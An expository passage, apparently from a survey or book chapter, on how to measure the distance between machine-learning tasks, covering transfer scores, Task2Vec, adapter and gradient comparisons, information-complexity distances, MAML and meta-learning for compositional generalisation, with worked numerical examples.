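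They first trained a network for each source task. They then froze its encoder, the part that turns an image into an internal representation, and trained a readout network to produce a target task's output from that representation. They kept the readout small and gave it 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks, because a large readout with plenty of data could have solved the target task mostly by itself.

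The errors on different targets have different scales, so Zamir and colleagues ranked the sources for each target. Suppose source A beats source B on 75% of test images, which is a ratio of 3 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and A beats C by 6 to 1. The scores are then in the proportion 6 : 2 : 1. Divided by their sum, they come to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. (When the ratios are not perfectly consistent, the main eigenvector of the table of ratios gives the best compromise.)

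These scores depend on which sources are compared. Without C, A would score 0.75, even though neither A nor the target has changed. A high score means only that a source is better than the others on the list, so the source may still not be useful.

The results were asymmetric, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Zamir and colleagues found that transfer worked better from surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face) to depth than from depth to normals. This was unexpected because one can calculate normals from depth by taking derivatives, but a step that is short to write down isn't necessarily easy for a network.

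Measured transfer also depends on how the network is trained. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) reports notable differences between how well tasks transfer in sequence and how well a network learns them together. It also points out that Taskonomy's readouts can find relationships only in the encoder's final representation, whereas tasks may share structure at other levels.

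A simpler measure fine-tunes the whole network. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, define the transfer distance from a to b as

(error on b after learning a first − error on b without a) / (error on b without a).

If learning task a first reduces the error on task b from 10% to 8%, the distance is −0.2. Good sources have negative distances, and a distance of zero means that learning task a made no difference.

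One can rescale this measure so that a task is at distance zero from itself. One model trains on a and then briefly on b, while another trains on b throughout. The distance is one minus the ratio of the first model's improvement on b to the second's. If the loss on b falls from 2.0 to 0.8 for the first model and to 0.5 for the second, the distance is 1 − 1.2/1.5 = 0.2.

Either way, every ordered pair of tasks needs its own training run, so 26 tasks need 650 runs. The resulting distances are specific to the network and training procedure used.

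### Sensitivity of weights

Task2Vec avoids most of these runs. It passes every task's data through the same "probe" network, which has already learned to recognise objects, and retrains only the final layer for each task. It then measures how much the output depends on each of the other weights. If someone changes a weight by a small amount δ, the predicted probabilities change by about

F × δ²,

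where F is the weight's Fisher information. A weight with a high F matters to the task, and one with an F of zero doesn't. Averaging F within each filter (a group of weights that detects one visual pattern) gives a list of numbers that has the same length for every task, however many labels it has.

The symmetric distance between two tasks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their rescaled lists, where each entry is divided by the sum of the two tasks' entries for that filter. With two filters and lists of (4, 1) and (1, 1), the rescaled lists are (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), and the distance is about 0.19.

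Achille and colleagues also define an asymmetric version, because a large and varied source task often helps more than a similar but small one:

d_asym(a → b) = d_sym(a, b) − α × d_sym(a, trivial task).

The last term lowers the asymmetric distance for sources that are far from the trivial task, which has nothing to learn. In their experiments, α was 0.15. Suppose one source is 0.30 from the target and 0.60 from the trivial task, while another is 0.25 from the target and 0.20 from the trivial task. Their asymmetric distances are 0.21 and 0.22, so the first source ranks slightly closer even though it is less similar to the target.

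The distance depends on which features the probe already responds to, because every task is measured through it. If none of the probe's filters responds to a feature, two tasks that both depend on that feature may look unrelated. Tasks can also come out close for reasons unrelated to a shared procedure. For example, recognising jeans, denim and ripped clothing came out close, presumably because these occur in the same pictures.

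According to Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, researchers consider such measures infeasible for language models because of their size. They compare adapters instead. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model, and it can change a layer's output only in a few directions, r of them. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions for two tasks, the similarity is

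‖U₁ᵀU₂‖ / √r,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are all perpendicular. Two planes that have one line in common and are otherwise perpendicular score 1/√2, or 0.71. Two random choices of 8 directions out of 4,096 would score only about 0.04, so a high score is unlikely to be chance.

Magakyan and colleagues tried this on six small tasks. The adapters for counting the letters in a list and counting the numbers in it were similar, and both were somewhat similar to the adapter for counting vowels and consonants in a sentence. This fits the idea that the adapters share something related to counting, but the measure doesn't show whether they share a counting procedure or only a similar answer format.

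### Gradients, influence and ablation

Other measures also use a network's internals, but they compare how it learns or what happens when part of it is missing. The gradient of a task's loss gives how the loss changes with each weight. If the gradients of two tasks point the same way, a training step that helps one task also helps the other. Dividing the angle between the gradients by 180° gives a distance of 0 for the same direction and 1 for opposite directions. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes a variant that averages the gradient over ten batches to reduce the effect of an unusual batch.

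The measured distance between the same two tasks depends on where the network is in its training. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and the losses of two tasks are (w − 1)² and (w − 2)². At w = 0, increasing w reduces both losses, so the distance is 0. At w = 1.5, increasing w raises the first loss and reduces the second, so the distance is 1.

The choice of data can also make gradient comparisons misleading. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradients reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples, with a sharp change at an overlap of about 30%. In MoleculeNet, a standard collection of chemistry tasks, the overlap is below 5%. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2 and found that similarity in meaning was a poor guide to similarity in their gradients.

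Influence overlap estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's answers on each of two tasks, then compares the two sets of estimates. But a model can learn two skills from the same documents without using the same mechanism for both. For example, a guidebook to Paris may teach it about both museums and cooking.

Ablation measures are closer to the research on circuits. One version switches off every component in turn, records how much the loss rises on each task, and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Another finds a small set of parameters S that is enough for each task and computes

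d(A, B) = (number of parameters in S_A but not in S_B) / (number in S_A).

This measure is asymmetric. If A needs 10 parameters and B needs the same 10 plus 30 more, the distance is 0 from A to B and 30/40 = 0.75 from B to A. The circuits for copying and repeating strings had roughly this relationship.

Raw overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Less is MoE* (2026) trimmed a language model separately for each of eight benchmarks and compared the parts it kept. Every pair overlapped by at least 53.6%. The highest overlap, 69.6%, was between two sets of Chinese exam questions, and two programming tests reached 66.5%. Similar benchmarks tended to overlap more, but even unrelated ones shared more than half their parts. If the trimming keeps half of the parts each time, two random selections would overlap by 50% on average.

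Selecting fewer components lowers the overlap expected by chance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects only the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, so two random selections would have a Jaccard index of about 0.0005. It also compares the overlap within domains with the overlap between domains, and tests the difference against 10,000 random assignments of tasks to domains.

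Overlap can also fall short of 100% within a single task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports a 73% overlap between two ways of prompting for the same task, which would put the task 0.27 away from itself if distance is one minus overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) addresses this by splitting one task's data in half and finding a circuit for each half. The overlap between these two circuits is about the most one can expect between different tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of the judging tasks tested shared about half or more of their components, and the circuits for the two halves of a single task overlapped at least as much.

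### Counting the bits that remain to be learned

Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) try to define a distance between tasks in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*. They extend the conditional complexity K(y | x) from strings to learning tasks, where labels can be noisy and a learner could memorise them.

A task here is a dataset D of inputs and labels. A model p gives a probability for every label of every input. The complexity of the task is

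C(D) = min over p of [L(p) + K(p)].

K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model's probabilities. L(p) is the loss, which is also the number of bits needed to give the correct labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model. Their sum is therefore the length of a complete description of the labels, consisting of a rule and a list of corrections.

This total doesn't separate learning from memorising. A thousand coin tosses used as labels have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but there is nothing to learn from them. Achille and colleagues therefore look at how the loss falls as the model gets longer. The structure function gives the lowest loss possible with a model of at most t bits:

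S(t) = min L(p) over all p with K(p) ≤ t.

The function is a straight line for random labels, because each extra bit of model can memorise one label, which reduces the loss by one bit. For a task with structure, the function falls steeply at first because a short rule predicts many labels. Once only exceptions remain, it falls by just one bit of loss per extra bit of model.

They choose a model's length by minimising L(p) + β × K(p), where β is the weight on each bit of the model. Suppose a task has 1,000 yes-or-no labels and three candidate models. Guessing takes almost no bits to write down, a rough rule takes 100 bits and is right 90% of the time, and a detailed rule takes 300 bits and is right 99% of the time.

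| Model | Length K | Loss L | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rough rule | 100 | 469 | 569 | 769 |
| Detailed rule | 300 | 81 | 381 | 981 |

The detailed rule is best at β = 1 and the rough rule at β = 3. Guessing is best when β is above about 5.3. A β-minimal sufficient statistic is a model with the lowest total at a given β and, if several tie, the shortest of them. For random labels at β = 1, memorising everything ties with guessing, so the minimal statistic is guessing, the shorter model. This is the correct result, since random labels have no structure.

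The distance from task D₁ to task D₂ is

d(D₁ → D₂) = max over p₁, min over p₂, of K(p₂ | p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ range over the β-minimal sufficient statistics of their tasks. In words, it is the number of bits one has to add to a best model of the first task to get a best model of the second.

The maximum and minimum matter when a task has several equally good models. Suppose the first task has models a and a′, the second has b and b′, and the conditional complexities are:

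| Starting from | To b | To b′ | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| a′ | 90 | 50 | 50 |

The learner can aim for whichever solution of the second task is nearer, so we take the minimum of each row. But it can't choose which solution of the first task its earlier training produced, so the distance is the larger of the two minimums, 50.

This also makes the triangle inequality work. Starting from any best model of D₁, the cheapest route to D₂ costs at most d(D₁ → D₂). It may end at any of the best models of D₂, but from each of them the route to D₃ costs at most d(D₂ → D₃). Joining the two programs takes a constant number of extra bits, so

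d(D₁ → D₃) ≤ d(D₁ → D₂) + d(D₂ → D₃) + constant.

If the definition used the best starting point, the argument would fail, because the first route might end at one model of D₂ and the second might start at a different one.

The distance from a combination of two tasks to either one should also be small. Achille and colleagues prove that it is at most a constant when the datasets are large samples from computable distributions and each example is tagged with the name of its task. The tags are necessary. In a large set of randomly labelled examples, some labels will happen to agree with a complicated rule. The examples with those labels form a subset that follows the rule, but the full set is still random, so without tags its best model contains nothing about the rule.

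No program can calculate K, so a usable version has to replace it. Achille and colleagues use the information in a network's weights. Before training, each weight could lie anywhere in a wide range, and after training it has to lie in a narrower one for the network to work. A weight that must be accurate to a thousandth of its original range carries about 10 bits, and one that could take any value carries none. Writing I for the total, the new distance is

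d(D₁ → D₂) = max over solutions of D₁, min over solutions of both, of I(both) − I(D₁).

It takes account of the network and the training method, but Achille and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer a true distance and lacks several of the earlier properties. The three models above show that even a task's distance from itself can be non-zero. If β = 3, the lengths stand for information in the weights, and the task is combined with a copy of itself, the losses double to 938 and 162 but the lengths stay the same. The totals are then 1,238 for the rough rule and 1,062 for the detailed one, so the detailed rule is the best model of the combination. It has 300 bits, while the best model of the task alone has 100, so the task is 200 bits away from itself. Subtracting totals also doesn't show whether the solution for both tasks contains the earlier solution, whereas K(p₂ | p₁) directly measures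 what is missing.

### Close but out of reach

Even when a short program can turn one model into another, gradient descent may never get from the first to the second. Training changes the weights in small steps that mostly reduce the loss, and there may be no path of such steps between two nearby solutions.

Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, treat training as the motion of a particle that random noise keeps pushing about. The chance of getting from the solution of one task to that of another within a given time is then approximately

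e^(−ΔC / 2N) × (contribution of all the paths between them).

ΔC is the increase in complexity, measured as loss plus weighted information as above. N is the amount of noise, which grows with the size of the training steps and shrinks with the number of examples per step. The exponential depends only on the two end points and corresponds to the distance between the tasks. The second factor, reachability, is close to zero if there are no likely paths, however small the distance is.

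Training time also depends on complexity. In the same approximation, but ignoring the paths, it grows as e^(ΔC / N), so a complexity increase of 2N multiplies training time by about 7 and an increase of 4N by about 55. The distance is thus a lower bound on the difficulty of fine-tuning, and the paths can make fine-tuning harder.

Achille, Paolini and colleagues cite experiments in which a network trained to recognise objects in slightly blurred pictures could not be fine-tuned to do well on sharp ones, even though the two tasks are nearly the same and use the same labels. They explain this by saying that early training on blurred pictures leads the network to a solution too far from the good solutions for sharp pictures.

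The networks that learned two separate adders are a milder case. Given a program for a + b, a program for c + d needs only an instruction to read different inputs, so the distance in bits is tiny. Gradient descent learned both sums, but it built the second adder from scratch instead of reusing the first.

### The test of Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford

When no weight is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford return the same distances. If both datasets contain the same graphs and only the final distances as answers, they are the same dataset. Every measure above then returns whatever it returns for a task and itself:

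| Measure | Distance between Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|
| Optimal transport (with outputs recast as labels) | 0 |
| Cross-learning score | 0 |
| Taskonomy's score | No fixed value, since it depends on the other sources |
| Transfer distance | The effect of learning the same task twice |
| Rescaled transfer distance | 0 |
| Task2Vec, symmetric | 0 |
| Task2Vec, asymmetric | Below 0, unless the task is trivial |
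| Adapters, gradients, influence, ablation | 0, apart from noise, if the network and prompts are the same |
| Conditional complexity of the best models | At most a constant |
| Information in the weights | Possibly above 0 |

The exceptions come from quirks of the formulas, not from queues or sweeps. The conditional complexity doesn't help either, because K(p) is the length of the shortest program that gives the right answers, whichever algorithm it uses.

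A distance of zero is right for someone choosing training data who cares only about final answers, since examples for one algorithm serve equally well for the other. It is wrong for someone who wants to predict how a network will fail, because Bellman-Ford has more steps over which small errors can add up. For someone removing a skill, it is partly right. It correctly reflects that both algorithms give a user the same ability, but if a network contains both and a developer removes only the one with the queue, the network can still compute shortest paths.

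If a distance measure obeys the triangle inequality and puts Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford at distance zero from each other, it must put Prim's algorithm equally far from both, because going from one to the other adds no distance. Such a measure can't represent the textbook view that Dijkstra's algorithm is closer to Prim's than Bellman-Ford is.

One remedy is to compare the steps as well as the answers. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their recursive language models. They counted the words in the records of how a model solved two problems, then computed a weighted Jaccard index, which is the sum of the smaller count of each word divided by the sum of the larger counts. By this measure, the records for long problems were closer to those for short versions of the same task than to those for other tasks.

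Applied to the four-vertex graph, the index can count steps instead of words:

| | Removals from the queue | Relaxations |
|---|---|---|
| Prim | 4 | 5 |
| Dijkstra | 4 | 5 |
| Bellman-Ford | 0 | 30 |

The similarity of Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford is (0 + 5)/(4 + 30) = 0.15, so their distance is 0.85. The distance between Prim and Dijkstra is now zero, although they return different trees. Recording the value of every key would make their distance nonzero, and recording single comparisons would change all three distances again.

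## What transfer learning and meta-learning assume about related tasks

People who fine-tune a network on a new task assume that this task is related to the old one, usually without measuring the distance between them. Meta-learning extends this assumption to a collection of tasks, on which a network trains so that it can learn another task from a few examples. Whether this works depends on how the new task relates to the others.

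### MAML step by step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which a little fine-tuning achieves a lot. It repeats four steps:

1. **Draw tasks.** The system picks a few tasks at random from a distribution of tasks.
2. **Inner update.** For each task i, it starts from the shared weights θ and takes a training step on a few examples, which gives θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). Here Lᵢ is the loss on the task, ∇ stands for the gradient and α is the size of the step.
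3. **Test.** It measures the loss of each adapted network on new examples of the same task.
4. **Outer update.** It changes the shared weights to reduce the sum of these losses: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is another step size.

The last step takes the gradient with respect to θ, so the gradient shows how the starting weights should change for the adapted networks to do better. The system then discards the adapted weights and keeps θ.

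For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, and there are two equally common tasks. Task A has the loss w² and task B has the loss 4(w − 10)². Ordinary multi-task learning minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives w = 8. MAML with α = 0.1 gives w = 2.

| Starting weight | Loss on A + loss on B, before the inner update | After the inner update |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (multi-task learning) | 64 + 16 = 80 | 41.0 + 0.6 = 41.6 |
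| 2 (MAML) | 4 + 256 = 260 | 2.6 + 10.2 = 12.8 |

MAML's starting weight performs much worse before fine-tuning but much better after it. Task B has a steep loss, so one fine-tuning step corrects most of the error. Fine-tuning reduces the error on task A slowly, so it helps to start close to A's solution.

An exact outer update requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra computation. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that leaves out these second derivatives. In the example, the approximation would settle at w = 5, with a loss of 20 after the inner update.

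### New tasks from the same distribution

MAML treats whole tasks as training examples, so guarantees about new tasks resemble the guarantees about new examples in ordinary learning. Suppose we test a meta-trained network on 100 new tasks drawn independently from the training distribution, and the error on each task lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average error on these tasks will be within 0.14 of the true average at least 95% of the time.

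This guarantee doesn't use a measure of distance between tasks. Two tasks from a broad distribution may have little in common, and a task outside the distribution may be almost identical to one inside it. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so a network could fail completely on a kind of task that makes up 1% of the distribution.

The designer chooses the distribution of tasks, and that choice affects what the network learns. If task B came up nine times as often as task A, the best starting weight would be about 6.9 instead of 2. Meta-training can also hurt performance on a new task. If the new task has the loss (w + 20)², one inner update from the meta-trained weight of 2 leaves a loss of 310, while one from an untrained weight of 0 leaves 256.

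A designer could build a family of graph tasks by changing the rule that computes new keys in the listing that Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms share. For example, replacing the sum of key[u] and w(u, v) with the larger of the two gives an algorithm that finds routes whose heaviest edge is as light as possible. Prim's algorithm belongs to the family, and so is covered by the guarantee, only if the designer allows rules that ignore key[u].

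In practice, designers choose training tasks that they already consider similar to the target. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, by Lake (2019), solved several SCAN tests with meta-learning. One training method shuffled the meanings of the commands, so that "jump" might mean LOOK in one task and something else in the next. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) notes that such methods have the disadvantage of needing a family of grammars already known to be structurally close to SCAN's. The method therefore relies on the designer's judgement of closeness, so using its success to define closeness would be circular.

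### Are near tasks those that transfer well?

Developers usually want more than a guarantee for one distribution. They want to know whether a method will work on a new task near the training tasks, which requires a measure of distance between tasks. The most direct measure is how much training on some tasks helps with another, but this makes the claim that near tasks transfer well true by definition. If a network doesn't benefit from its earlier training, the new task counts as far away, however similar it looked beforehand.

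One reply is that a distance measured on some pairs of tasks can predict transfer between other pairs. Similarly, defining temperature by the height of mercury in a tube would make "mercury rises when it gets hotter" true by definition, but the thermometer would still be useful because its reading also predicts when butter melts.

The triangle inequality gives one testable prediction, that the distance from task A to task C is at most the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. Measured transfer need not obey this rule, so the prediction can fail. Distances computed without measuring transfer, such as those based on adapters or on the sensitivity of weights, also give testable predictions.

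A good way to test a measure of distance between tasks is to hold out some pairs of tasks and use the distance to predict the transfer between them before measuring it. A harder test is to hold out every pair that includes certain tasks. Another is to measure the distance with one network and predict transfer in a different one.

The predictions also have to beat a simple baseline, because some sources help with everything and some targets are easy. Suppose training on source P gives 60% accuracy on target X and 40% on target Y, while training on source Q gives 50% on X. P seems to be 10 points better than Q, so the baseline predicts that Q will give 30% on Y, without using any relation between the tasks. A distance can improve on this prediction only if the measured accuracy differs from 30%. If it is 45%, for example, a good distance should have predicted the extra 15 points.

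The baseline covers all the ordered pairs of tasks in Taskonomy with only about 50 numbers, one for each source and one for each target. A distance that predicted the hidden pairs better than the baseline would be informative even if its designers had calibrated it on measured transfer.

### Same topic or same method?

In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more from problems on the same topic or from problems on another topic that are solved by the same method. They decided which tasks were related before measuring transfer, so their result isn't true by definition.

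Their first experiment crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), with two approaches:

- **Invariant reasoning** looks for something that stays the same. If you keep replacing two numbers on a blackboard with their sum, the total never changes, so the last number left equals the original total.
- **Double counting** counts the same thing in two ways. If each of 10 people shakes hands with 3 others, counting by person gives 30, but this counts every handshake twice, so there are 15.

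Each of the four combinations of topic and approach had 500 problems. A model was trained on 450 worked solutions from one combination and tested on all 500 problems from another. For example, if the target was probability with invariants, the source with the same approach was combinatorics with invariants, and the source with the same topic was probability with double counting.

Each combination served as the target once, so each also served once as the source with the same approach and once as the source with the same topic. If one set of problems is better training material, it raises both averages equally and doesn't change the difference between them. This controls for the source effects in the baseline above.

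A second experiment, with 800 problems, crossed number theory and geometry with two other approaches. The first, complement reasoning, counts the cases you don't want and subtracts them from the total. The second, the pigeonhole principle, is that if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two, so among 13 people at least two share a birth month.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the models were after training on the same approach than after training on the same topic, averaged over three training runs.

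| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.2 | 13.0 |
| Average | 10.8 | 14.3 |

The same approach won in all 40 combinations of model and target. Training on the same topic helped four of the models a little but made Qwen worse, by an average of 6.3 points in the first experiment and 11.7 in the second. More examples didn't make up for the wrong approach. In a smaller check with one training run per source, going from 150 to 450 examples raised the average gain from the same approach from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from the same topic stayed at about 2. The main experiments trained adapters, but training all the weights gave a similar advantage in four models. (Mistral's training did not converge.)

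A developer who chose training data by how similar its questions looked to the target problems would usually have picked the worse source. Goudarzi and colleagues matched each target problem with the most similar problem in each source, using numerical representations of their meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, the average similarity was 0.739 for the source with the same topic and 0.705 for the source with the same approach. In the second experiment the gap was much wider, at 0.727 against 0.544. Counting shared words ranked the sources in the same order.

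This comparison covers only the problem statements, though the models also trained on worked solutions. Solutions that use the same approach probably share a lot of wording even when their topics differ. A distance computed from the solutions might therefore have given the right order, so the result is not evidence against text-based measures in general.

The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the problems and then solved each of them eight more times without being told which approach to use. Three other language models labelled the approaches in these solutions, and a problem stayed in the dataset only if all three agreed. The three labelling models may make the same mistakes, and the boundary between the approaches is sometimes unclear. People checked the answers to only 50 problems. The filter also favours problems with one obvious method, so problems with the same approach may be more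 alike in this dataset than in a textbook.

The averages don't show how much the advantage varied between approaches. In the second experiment, it was about 25 points when the target used the pigeonhole principle and about 4 when it used complements. One explanation is that pigeonhole problems are better training material. If they are better by about 10 points, and sharing an approach helps by about 14 points more than sharing a topic, the expected advantages would be 24 and 4. Another is that many pigeonhole problems have answers with the same form. For example, you need 2 × 12 + 1 = 25 people to be sure that three share a birth month, and a model could learn to multiply and add one without learning much else.

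Despite these doubts, the experiment shows that one can specify a relation between tasks in advance and use it to predict which source will help more. But "same approach" is only a yes-or-no label, and a distance would also have to measure how far apart two different approaches are.

### Similarity within a prompt

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, also found that surface similarity was a poor predictor of transfer, but they used the word in a different sense. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a simple task in the prompt, such as writing a word twice. They then replaced the model's activity on these examples with its average activity on examples of another task, such as writing a word in capitals. Transfer meant that the model switched to the other task. This involved no learning, since the weights didn't change.

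The eight tasks gave 56 ordered pairs. Surface similarity was almost uncorrelated with transfer (−0.05). Similarity in the network's internal activity correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.31, but this accounts for only about 10% of the variation in transfer. The form of the output strongly affected transfer. For example, writing words in capitals did not transfer to the same task with a full stop at the end.

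Most pairs had only ten test prompts, and most showed transfer below 10%. If the 56 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.31 to 0.22 for the first correlation and about 0.05 to 0.53 for the second. These intervals overlap, and the real uncertainty is larger because each task appears in 14 pairs. Transfer was 100% from capitals to doubling a number and 0% in the reverse direction, but this asymmetry is hard to interpret because a word can't be doubled.

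### Learning to compose by practice

Meta-learning can also teach composition, if every training task requires it. Lake and Baroni had found that ordinary networks couldn't carry out the command "jump twice". Six years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a small transformer on 100,000 invented languages, a method they called meta-learning for compositionality.

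In each training episode, the network received example instructions with their outputs and had to carry out new instructions in the same language. In the test language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" gives three red circles. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" gives a blue circle, then a red one. Memorising the words' meanings did not help because they changed between episodes, so the network had to infer them from the examples and combine them.

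Unlike MAML, this method has no inner update. The examples are part of the input, and the network's weights stay fixed for each new language.

Twenty-five people learned the same test language from 14 examples and got 80.7% of the new instructions right. The network got 82.4% right when it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, and 100% when it gave its most probable answer. On outputs longer than those in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%.

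The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them, which makes the similarity less surprising. The 100% score is better evidence that the network could compose, although it comes from the most systematic of ten training runs.

The meta-trained network had an error rate of 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test, compared with 99.27% for an ordinary transformer. On the parts of COGS that test familiar words in new places, its error rate was 0.87%, compared with 6.08%. But it failed every example in SCAN's length test and in the three parts of COGS that test new sentence structures. Its training episodes for these benchmarks had changed the meanings of words without providing practice in longer outputs or new structures.

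Lake and Baroni also conclude that a test instruction can differ from the examples in its episode, but the episode as a whole has to resemble the training episodes. The network can compose in a new language because it was trained to compose in many similar ones. This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubt that neural networks could be systematic at all, but the designer still has to choose which kinds of composition to train the network on.

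Good results on one SCAN test may not carry over to another. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) reports that a method that creates extra training data scored 82% on the "jump" and "around right" tests but below 52% on splits designed to have high compound divergence.

In *Challenges of Acquiring Compositional Inductive Biases via Meta-Learning*, Mitchell, Finn and Manning (2021) started with the preference they wanted a network to learn, a tendency to compose, and looked for a family of tasks that would produce it. Usually the tasks are given and the network has to learn a useful preference from them. On SCAN, the results depended strongly on the family of tasks and on how they chose the examples for each episode. They describe the existing methods as brittle and hard to interpret.

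### Compositional-ARC

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied Lake and Baroni's method to shapes on a grid. In each episode, three features of an object determine what happens to it. For example, every L-shaped object might rotate, every green object might move one cell to the right, and every object with a certain neighbour might grow to the left. The network gets six examples with one change each and six with two changes each. It then has to transform an object that has all three features.

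The network had only 5.7 million parameters. The test used combinations of three changes that never occurred together in training. Training might include moving, rotating and reflecting an object, while the test required moving, rotating and extending one. The network transformed 78.26% of the test objects correctly on the main data split and averaged 86.73% over four splits.

Examples with two changes were essential, since average accuracy fell to 21.01% without them, compared with 75.27% without the examples of single changes. This fits Yuan and colleagues' results with pairs of string functions.

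GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all scored below 3%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer systems are far better at ARC puzzles. The comparison is also uneven, because the small network had trained on almost 83,000 episodes of exactly this form, while the language models had only a prompt. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained on ARC puzzles scored 0.70%. Fine-tuning it on the examples in the test episodes as well raised its score to 78.20%, about the same as the small network's. Such a large gain from a little practice is what one would expect if the language model had lacked familiarity with the task more than the ability to combine changes.

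Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network on a more varied set of changes, including movements in every direction, and it scored 88.10%. But all their grids were the same size, and they don't know how well the method would handle more complicated changes.

### Rules or their statistical traces

A network can do well on new tasks from a distribution without learning the rules that generated it. Its average score is a poor guide to whether it has learned them. A score of 82% could mean that the network makes occasional mistakes in every language, or that it handles 82% of the languages perfectly and fails on the rest. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) tested five trained networks on 200 episodes one by one and examined those with the lowest accuracy. It concludes that meta-learned networks can recombine parts without composing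 them.

*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to separate rules from the statistical patterns they produce. The player sees a seven-by-seven grid of covered tiles with one red tile showing, and has to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each grid is a separate task. On the compositional grids, the red tiles form a chain, a tree or a loop, which a program builds by repeatedly applying a simple rule.

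The researchers also needed grids with similar statistics but no such rule. They trained a second network on the compositional grids to predict the colour of a hidden tile from all the other tiles. Then they started with a random grid and repeatedly used this network to set a new colour for one tile at a time. The resulting grids had about as many red tiles as the compositional grids and similar patterns among neighbouring tiles, but most were not proper chains, trees or loops.

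People did better on the compositional grids, while a meta-learning network did better on the grids without a rule, even though a separate copy of it had trained for a million rounds on each kind. On a chain, people tended to follow its direction once they recognised it, but the network still tried tiles off to the side. People, unlike the network, also became more accurate in the second half of a compositional grid, as one would expect if they first identify the rule and then apply it.

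When Kumar and colleagues gave the network a layer suited to spatial patterns, it did better than people on the grids without a rule but still did worse on the compositional ones. They caution that this doesn't show that networks can't learn such rules through meta-learning, only that this widely used design tended to learn statistical patterns instead.

A follow-up, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), extended the test to eight rules, such as symmetry and copying a shape, and four network designs, including a transformer. On average, people again did better with the rules, while all four designs did better without them. However, the original design did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses, and people did about equally well with and without symmetry.

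The comparison has two weaknesses. People already knew what a rectangle is before they played the game, while the networks started without that knowledge. And a neural network produced the grids that follow no rule, so those grids may contain patterns that are especially easy for other neural networks to learn.

The experiments are also evidence about how to measure the distance between tasks. Some networks trained only on grids with a rule did better on the grids without one than on new grids from their own training distribution. A distance based on the generating rules would predict the opposite, because it would place the new grids with the same rule closer to the training grids.

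## Computing a distance from shared subroutines

Another way to measure the distance between two tasks is to list the subroutines each one needs and compare the lists. This takes no training runs, and it can distinguish Dijkstra's algorithm from Bellman-Ford even when they give the same answers. But the result depends on how someone divides each task into subroutines.

### The compositional problem graph

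In *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization*, Chang, Levine and colleagues (2018) relate tasks with a compositional problem graph. Its nodes are kinds of representation, such as English, French and Spanish sentences. A task pairs an input node with an output node, and a solution is a path between them. For example, one can translate English into Spanish directly or through French. Each step on the path is a subproblem that other tasks may share.

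Mendez and Eaton's (2022) survey, *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, draws the graph with subroutines as nodes, which makes them easier to count. In one example, the tasks are to count the cats in a picture, count the dogs, locate the largest cat and locate the largest dog. Each task is a path through two of four subroutines: detecting cats, detecting dogs, counting, and locating the largest. A learner that has found the subroutines for any three of the tasks already has both subroutines it needs for the fourth.

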